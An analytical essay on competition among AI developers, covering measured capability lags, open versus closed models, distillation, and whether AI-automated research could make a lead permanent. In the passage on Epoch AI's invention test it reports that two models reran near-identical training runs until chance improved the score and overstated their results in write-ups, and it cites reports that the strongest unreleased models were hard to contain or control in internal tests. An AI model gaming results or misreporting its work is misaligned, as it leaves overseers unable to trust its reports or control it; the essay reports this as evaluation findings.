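According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), survival 30 days after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. Deaths from all causes differed by a similar amount. Competition did not noticeably raise spending, and Gaynor and colleagues valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

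Few people having a heart attack choose their hospital, so patient choice probably helped them by improving how the whole hospital was managed. The American Economic Association mentions a 2015 study that found better management practices in English hospitals with more competition. Patients who could choose also moved toward hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better heart-attack survival, which gave managers a reason to improve all three.

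England had tried hospital competition before, in the 1990s, with worse results. Hospitals then negotiated over price as well as quality, and buyers had very little information about quality. Propper and colleagues found in 2004 that competition under those rules had lowered the quality of care. When quality is hard to see, a hospital that cuts corners to offer a lower price may lose few patients. Research from the United States is mixed even where prices are fixed. Most studies of Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, find that competition improves care, but one study of the Los Angeles area found the opposite.

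### What carries over to AI

New York's garages and England's hospitals had fixed prices, so they had to compete on what their customers valued. Drivers wanted to pass the test, while patients wanted to get well. Competition therefore hurt safety when the harm fell on other people and helped it when the harm fell on the customer.

AI products can cause both kinds of harm. A coding tool that deletes a customer's files will lose business, so competition should make such tools safer as long as customers can tell which ones are reliable. A model that helps a criminal attack somebody else's computers mostly harms people who never bought it. Some customers may prefer a model with weaker safety filters, because filters also block legitimate requests. The garages are the better guide to this second kind of harm, and the stricter test there almost eliminated the effect of competition. Nobody yet has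 an equally clear test for whether an AI model is safe, so regulators can't simply copy New York's solution.

The studies of pioneers apply less well to AI, because they mostly measured sales. A company can lead in sales for reasons other than technical skill, as Head & Shoulders did in dandruff shampoo. A brand can keep its customers for decades with a product that hardly changes, but an AI developer has to earn its technical lead again with every new model. This research is therefore more useful for guessing who will have the most users in 2035 than which company will be first to reach a dangerous new capability.

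The harms in these studies were also limited. One lenient garage adds some pollution, and a later team can redo a poor protein structure. The total harm is roughly the sum of many small mistakes, so an average effect is a good measure of what competition did. But a single mistake by one AI company could cause a disaster that harms everyone, so even a small reduction in care might be very harmful.

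## Measured gaps between AI developers and how followers close them

Studies of other industries judged pioneers mostly by their sales. In AI, outside researchers test most important models soon after release, so they can estimate how many months one developer's technology is behind another's.

### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

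The seven-week figure is for individual models, so it makes the leading firms look less secure than they are. When OpenAI followed o3 with o3-pro in 2025, this counted as a change of lead even though OpenAI stayed in front. Some of the other changes are probably noise, because the top models are often only a point or two apart.

### Two ways to count a gap

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score, which researchers can find from past results. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to match the leader's current score, counted from when the leader reached it. Researchers have to forecast this gap.

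The two gaps are equal only if both firms improve at the same pace. If the leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 24 points a year, it was at the follower's level four months ago. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present level.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated both gaps for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 compared Kimi K3 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which launched in April and which scaling01 puts at 161. Kimi K3 was 5.5 points short, and Moonshot had been gaining about 14 points a year, so scaling01 expected Moonshot to reach 161 in late December, 8.6 months after Anthropic.

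Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. On 4 November it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Claude Fable 5, a model that scaling01 rates one point below Mythos. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports this result on a different index, made by Artificial Analysis, where Moonshot's models look closer to the frontier.

### Gaps between wealthy American firms

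The table uses scores that Epoch AI published in late May 2026. Each model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first model, from any firm, that scored at least as high. The table includes Moonshot for comparison.

| Developer | Best released model | Score | First model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 159.4 | The same model | None |
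| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February | 156.6 | The same model | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 156.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 9 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 20 April | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 22 weeks |

The order of the American firms could easily be wrong. Muse Spark's error range, for example, runs from about 151 to 164. Anthropic's place also depends on whether Mythos Preview counts. If it does, Anthropic led in April, although its best publicly available model was two months behind.

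By October, Lambert (2026) judged in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Meta's newest model trailed only Anthropic's best on traditional benchmarks and was similar to OpenAI's and Google's. With gaps this small, one good release could reverse the order.

### Gaps between closed and open-weight models

Most published lags compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight ones. They therefore largely compare rich American firms with much poorer Chinese ones. One exception is Amazon's open-weight Ergo, which according to Raschka was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, so money alone doesn't close the gap.

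Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it measured the lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

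That test favors the follower. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher best-estimate score. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI measured frontier progress of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so six months seems a better estimate of the lag than four.

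In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. They compared models by their average score on benchmarks chosen to suit each era, with the best score on each benchmark set to 100.

- In the early era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the first serious open-weight challenger, Llama 2, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after its release.
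- In the reasoning era, which began with o1 in September 2024, the first gap was only 12.1 points, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 closed it in 8.5 months.
- In the current era of agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed GPT-5.2 in six.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the closing time halves with each era, but three eras are weak evidence of a trend. The leaders also sped up, releasing a new model every 213 days on average in the early era, every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the current one. Dividing the closing times by these intervals puts the followers 2.4 releases behind, then 2.2, then about three. The followers matched the first model of each era sooner, but by then the leaders had released about as many newer models as before, or more.

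Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. In *How far behind are open models*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) used 17 benchmarks and measured how long open-weight models took to reach a threshold, such as 50% correct, after a closed model first reached it. The gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in hacking tests shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

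Some of the recent estimates below come from a second hacking test, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and a test with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| What the researchers tested | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
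| Public benchmarks (Ihle and colleagues) | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (Ihle and colleagues) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The most important difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Developers can't see the questions in a private benchmark, so tuning their models to it is much harder. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the lag on real work is longer still, because big closed labs get more feedback from paying customers. But researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

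The measured gap can depend as much on the index as on the model. scaling01 found Kimi K3 less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis' main index, compared with four or five months on Epoch AI's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has closed almost completely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The longer estimates seem more believable, mostly because the gap widens when developers can't see the test.

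### Buying compute and hiring researchers

The most direct way to catch up is to get more compute, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu, two of the leading Chinese developers, combined. At the end of that year, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

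American export controls make this route slow for Chinese firms, however much money they have. They can rent chips abroad, smuggle them or wait for Chinese factories to improve, but Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. Wealthy American followers don't have this problem. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and each can move capacity from the rest of the business to its lab.

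Late entrants can also pay for researchers and their know-how, which helps rich firms far more than poor ones. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek even after adjusting for living costs. Some researchers leave the richest labs for smaller ones, but many others move to the richest labs, especially from universities.

### Copying what the leader found out

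A follower can learn that something is possible without hiring anyone. Once one lab has shown that a method works, others can put their effort into it with much less risk. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did.

One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from little more than a general description. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much compute to train. Another example is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is close to a guess. Epoch AI also reports,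 from word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that spillovers can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't skip most of the research.

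Leaders also benefit from followers' work. A rich lab can read a poor lab's papers and examine its open-weight models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers building products on Chinese models. If one firm has ten times as much compute as another and both become twice as efficient, the compute gap between them is still tenfold.

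### Inventing something new

Copying alone can't make a firm with little compute the first to reach a new level, so Epoch AI treats invention as the only way such a firm could overtake the leaders. Catching up still helps, because a firm that has caught up needs only a small discovery to take the lead.

There is some reason to expect inventions from poorer labs. A shortage of compute gives them a strong incentive to save it, and DeepSeek has developed widely admired methods for doing so. A risky idea also costs less to try in a small training run than in a huge one.

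But rich firms have the better record of innovation. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the rules for predicting how they improve with scale, and reasoning models. Testing an idea properly takes a lot of compute, because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Some ideas also save more compute in larger training runs, so the firm with the largest runs gains the most from them. Epoch AI thinks that labs with more compute probably innovate faster, and that AI research tools could add to their advantage.

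### Learning from the leader's model

Distillation is the catch-up method that most clearly helps followers more than leaders. A strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and a developer trains its own "student" model on the results. A leader can distill its own models into cheaper ones, but it has no stronger rival to learn from.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves vary widely. Developers distilled R1 into smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a test of graduate-level science, the resulting models matched ordinary models trained with several times as much compute. On a mathematics test, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more. Epoch AI distrusts such results because they come from single benchmarks, and it looks for cases in which a distilled model keeps a wide range of abilities.

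- Olmo 3, an open-weight model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Its developers made other improvements too, so six is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.
- OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini version does much worse on some other tests.

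From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of words, were enough to distill R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount used to distill R1.

Distillation preserves some abilities better than others. R1 scored 97% on the mathematics test and 72% on the science test, while a student model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) scored 93% and 49%. Distillation also can't replace the long process of trial and error by which models learn to reason and act, so a follower has to build its own practice tasks for that. And the leader can prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it private.

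### A poor follower and a wealthy one

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and a poor follower has 10. If distillation cuts the compute needed to reach a given level to a quarter, the follower can reach the level that would otherwise take 40 units. With the sixfold saving that Olmo 3 sets as an upper limit, it can reach the level that would otherwise take 60.

OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in each of the last two years for which it has published figures. A leader growing at that rate would have had 10 units just over two years ago and 40 units ten months ago. Distillation would therefore shorten the poor follower's lag from about two years to ten months, or to less than six months with the sixfold saving. The measured lags are in about the same range. This match may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores improvements in the leader's methods and the time a follower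 needs to copy them.

Now suppose a wealthy follower has 100 units of compute, the same as the leader, but doesn't know a technique that makes training three times as efficient. The table shows how much each follower's compute is worth before and after it learns the technique, when the leader's is worth 100.

| Follower | Before it learns the technique | After |
|---|---|---|
| Poor: 10 units, with a fourfold saving from distillation | 13 | 40 |
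| Wealthy: 100 units | 33 | 100 |
| Wealthier than the leader: 200 units | 67 | 200 |

While the technique is secret, the leader stays ahead even if a rival has twice as much compute. Once everyone knows it, the ranking depends only on compute. A very rich follower can therefore overtake the leader by copying its methods and then using more compute, which a poor follower can't afford to do.

Leaders keep improving their methods while followers copy them. If a follower takes six months to work out each new technique and three months to train a model with it, its methods are always nine months old. If the leader's methods become three times as efficient every year, the follower needs about 2.3 times the leader's compute to match it. By Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, no firm had 2.3 times the compute of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A wealthy late entrant that only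 copies would therefore probably stay behind all three. To catch up, it would have to learn their methods faster, most likely by hiring people who already know them, or find something new.

More compute can't always make up for weaker methods. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI trained Grok 4 with more than seven times the compute of GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored between two and three points higher.

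### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no firm commitments.

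Distillation is common in other countries too, and it isn't illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, so a company that distills their models to build a competitor may be breaking a contract.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Later documents describe companies automating the process. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

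The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts could be right, because a fourfold saving would close more than half of a tenfold gap, measured in doublings, and could well be the largest single contribution. But a developer would still need good engineering to turn the teacher's answers into a strong model.

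scaling01 suggests a possible test of how much Chinese models depend on distillation. The best American models refuse many hacking requests, so a rival can't easily distill that skill from them. Models that depended heavily on distillation should therefore be further behind in hacking than in other work. GLM-5.2 does look weaker in AISI's longest hacking exercises than in the coding benchmarks its developer published. But the lags of four to seven months that AISI and Barry measured in hacking are hardly longer than the six months on Epoch AI's stricter general test. So the evidence doesn't settle how much of the catching up comes from distillation.

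### Unreleased models and cheap ones

All of these lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out any time the leader keeps a finished model private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of at most 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. On those figures, the hidden part of the lead has shrunk but could still be almost four months, about as long as some of the measured gaps. American labs also seem to test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and scaling01 guesses that this could add another month.

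Many followers may not be trying to overtake anyone. A developer can aim for a model that is slightly less capable and much cheaper, but on a capability index it will look like a firm that tried to reach the frontier and failed. Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, although most Claude users don't go through it. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. But a cheap model can take business from the leader once it is good enough for most jobs, so a leader may feel pressure from rivals that are months behind.

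## Whether AI that speeds up AI research would make a lead permanent

Every developer has so far depended on human researchers, and its rivals can hire them. If AI models took over most of the research, the leader would have the best researchers simply because it had the best model. Some people conclude that late entry would then become impossible. Their argument has four steps:

1. The leader puts its best model to work on AI research.
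2. No rival has a model as good, so the leader's research goes faster.
3. The leader's next model is further ahead, and it speeds up the research again.
4. Eventually no follower can catch up, whatever it spends.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a feedback loop of machines improving themselves, as Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* recounts. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* applies the idea to competing companies, where the first to automate AI research stands to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI adds that a rich developer can run more copies of the best models on its own research, so its lead in capability could grow even if its lead in compute did not.

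### How a constant lag becomes a large gap

If a follower is *d* months behind and capability doubles every *T* months, the leader is 2^(*d*/*T*) times as capable. The table compares a six-month lag with a two-month one, which is closer to the recent gaps between wealthy American developers.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | With a two-month lag |
|---|---|---|
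| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4 times |

The rows for seven and four months show real trends. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the software tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

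The follower's lag in months need not grow. Suppose two firms have equal compute, and each cuts its doubling time from twelve months to three when its model becomes good enough to automate research. The leader gets there six months before the follower, and during those six months its advantage grows from 1.4-fold to fourfold. Once the follower automates too, the advantage stays at fourfold, because the follower is going through the same stages six months later. The lag grows only if the leader has something else that the follower lacks, such as extra compute bought with the revenue from its better model.

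A constant lag could still decide the contest if a fourfold or 64-fold advantage let the leader take most of the customers, or most of the chips, before the follower reached the same level. Nobody knows how large the advantage would have to be. If progress instead hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it six months after the leader and the gap would close. Anthropic considers a stall possible but unlikely.

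### How much AI speeds up research now

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and a typical engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day its human researchers worked. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

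The best outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

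Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

It's also unclear whether Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. On METR's main measure, a version of Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's progress sped up 1.9-fold, compared with 1.4-fold when METR included every developer's models. But METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other firms' models, and either could explain the difference. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level on Epoch AI's own index in late November.

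Models are much worse at inventing things. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that technique, an AI model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

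On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have got even that much by reusing older ideas. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. One method is a small sample, and Owen and Bye expect models to improve quickly, but these results fall far short of what running a laboratory would require.

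Judgment is another weak point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had models design new evaluations for METR. METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and its Mythos Preview model suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In a separate set where the researcher had chosen well, models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

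These findings are compatible with METR's estimate. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents do well where success is easy to verify, as it is in much of engineering. AI now seems to multiply the output of people who still choose the research direction, and a wealthy late entrant can hire such people.

### Whether labor or compute sets the pace

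An AI that is better at research helps most at a firm that is short of researchers, and much less at one whose researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent progress came from extra compute and half from better software, which in turn depends on labor and on compute for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar model to work out what doubling Anthropic's overall pace would require. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that

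software progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

Making software improve three times as fast with the same compute therefore takes nine times the labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times the labor. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

On these assumptions, compute already limits progress considerably, since ten times the labor only doubles the pace. The limit could be much tighter. Kwa, also of METR, argues that eight times as much code need not make research eight times as fast when other work is the bottleneck. If coding is half of a project and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as fast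 as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

On the other side, METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI think the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments would help most. An obvious one would give similar research teams different amounts of compute and measure how much the teams with less compute slow down.

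### The value of a withheld model

If the leader sells access to its best model, a follower can use the same model for its own research, if the terms of use allow it. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. A rival with 1,000 researchers could match that for roughly $150 million a year, which is not much for Meta. The leader's research advantage therefore depends on models it keeps to itself, or on running far more copies than anyone else.

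*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of Anthropic's produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

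METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of how much a better model speeds up AI research. METR randomly gave people either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

Suppose a leader's private model gives it this much extra labor in all its research. Under Cotra's formula, its software would improve √1.8, or 1.34, times as fast as a rival's. If software accounts for half of progress, as Forethought assumes, the leader would be about 17% faster overall and would gain two months on its rival each year. That advantage is useful, but a rival could cancel it with a good hire or a lucky discovery. A much better private model would give a larger advantage. One script is also weak evidence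 about research in general.

A leader that withholds a model gives up revenue that would have paid for compute, and a model too dangerous to release may also be too dangerous to use freely inside the company. Mills's sources say that the strongest models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to reserve future models for internal use, while others want to stop training them. Only the first policy would give a company a research advantage from a model it withholds.

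### Leaks and pauses

Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers." So at least one leading developer believes it knows things that would help its rivals.

Automation might make it easier for the leader to keep its research discoveries secret. If AI agents find thousands of small improvements, no departing employee could remember them all. But theft would become more damaging, because anyone who stole the leader's model would also get its automated researchers and, with plenty of compute, could run many of them.

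Imitation could also get easier if a follower's own models could work out the details from a rumor or a published paper. They can't do this reliably yet, so a follower that learns the leader's secret still needs people who can make it work. Epoch AI tested newer models that probably had the human method in their training data, and these models fell short of the paper's result. Fable 5 also fell short when it had the paper's full text.

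A leader can also lose some of its lead by pausing. If it paused for three months while the follower carried on, a six-month lead would shrink to three months. At a three-month doubling time, the leader's advantage would fall from fourfold to twofold. Anthropic accepts that one lab pausing alone would mainly change who is in front. Proposed waiting periods before a stronger model helps build the next one would have a similar effect if they applied only to the leader.

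OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that partial restrictions set a company back less than this. On 7 August it limited work on its Astra model to more secure facilities. Over the following week, the computing power its training workloads devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. Research continued on weaker models, although a company in this position loses some of the benefit of having the strongest one.

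### A follower that automates later on a larger scale

Compute might become more valuable once AI does the research. When people do the research, more chips speed up only their experiments, so by Cotra's formula twice the compute makes software improve 1.4 times as fast. But AI researchers also run on chips, so a firm with twice the compute could run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, which would make its software improve twice as fast.

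In the earlier example, the leader doubles its capability every three months once it has automated its research. If the follower has 1.5 times as much compute and its pace rises in proportion, it doubles every two months. That is about the compute advantage OpenAI had over Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. The follower automates six months late and starts two doublings behind, but it gains one doubling every six months, so it catches up a year after automating.

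This is probably optimistic, because extra copies may duplicate each other's work. If the follower's pace rose only with the square root of its compute, catching up would take more than two years. During that time the leader would have the better product, and it could spend the proceeds on chips until the follower no longer had an advantage in compute.

The feedback argument is therefore most convincing when the leader also has the most compute. A firm as rich as Google might recover from automating AI research six months late, but I would not expect a firm to recover if it also had less compute than the leader.

 

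### What to watch until the end of 2028

| Observation | Would favor a permanent lead | Would favor followers |
|---|---|---|
| Lags between the wealthy developers | One firm stays in front and its lead grows to many months | The lead keeps changing hands within weeks or months |
| Epoch AI's invention test, repeated with methods the models haven't seen | Models match the human method, starting with the leader's private ones | Models keep falling far short |
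| A developer whose compute stops growing for a while | Its progress keeps speeding up | Its progress slows down |
| The release of a model that the leader had long held back | Rivals have nothing close to it | Rivals soon release something similar |
| A firm that automates late but has more compute | It stays behind | It overtakes |

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so some of these tests may come within the two years. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* rates more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. Repeating the ratings would show whether AI is starting to automate the choice of research directions, as it has with coding, or whether people still make that choice.

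More data may not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can fit the same evidence into opposite forecasts. For example, a rise in the share of code that AI writes is consistent with both forecasts. The lags are a better test, especially if outside evaluators can measure them on internal models as well as public ones.

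## Two wealthy late entrants: Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI set out to catch OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when those firms were already well ahead. Both had far more money than most followers, and both got close. By late 2026 Meta was selling what it called a frontier model, while xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was telling his staff that they had fallen behind and that their chips might earn more if rented to rivals. But xAI had the better model as recently as August 2026, so Meta isn't clearly the success or xAI the failure.

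### Meta's restart

Meta had run an AI research lab since 2013, and for a while its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models in the world. Llama 4, released in April 2025, damaged that reputation. Meta later admitted, according to Fortune (2026), that it had produced some of its published benchmark scores with specialized versions it never released, and the version people could download did worse.

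Two months later Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the deal also brought in Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, whom Mark Zuckerberg put in charge of a new division, Superintelligence Labs. Meta spent that summer recruiting from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering a few people more than $100 million each. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became the division's chief scientist.

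The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 at release. Some of that jump came from reasoning step by step before answering, a method the whole industry already knew but the Llama 4 models did not use. Even so, Epoch AI's separate index put Muse Spark only nine weeks behind the first model to reach its level.

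Muse Spark was noticeably weaker as an agent. On a test of realistic office work, its rating was 1427, compared with 1676 for GPT-5.4. If these ratings work like chess ratings, graders would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times in five. Gizmodo's *Meta's First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn't Exactly Spark Joy* described the release as catching up rather than leaping ahead, which seems fair.

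Meta then released three more versions by early September. With the July version, it charged outside developers for access to its models for the first time. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how it set out to compete on price. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the publicly available model cost $0.55 per task on the index, less than any other model that scored 59 or more. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score and cost $0.95. A stronger version, available only to Meta's partners, took first place by about a point on a test of customer service at a bank.

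### How good Muse Wonder is

Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes them as the product of a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months earlier. Meta trained both models at Prometheus, a data center that can draw about a gigawatt. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta plans up to $145 billion of capital spending in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 figure. That money also pays for the computers behind Facebook, Instagram and the advertising business, so Meta is spending less than the full amount on catching up.

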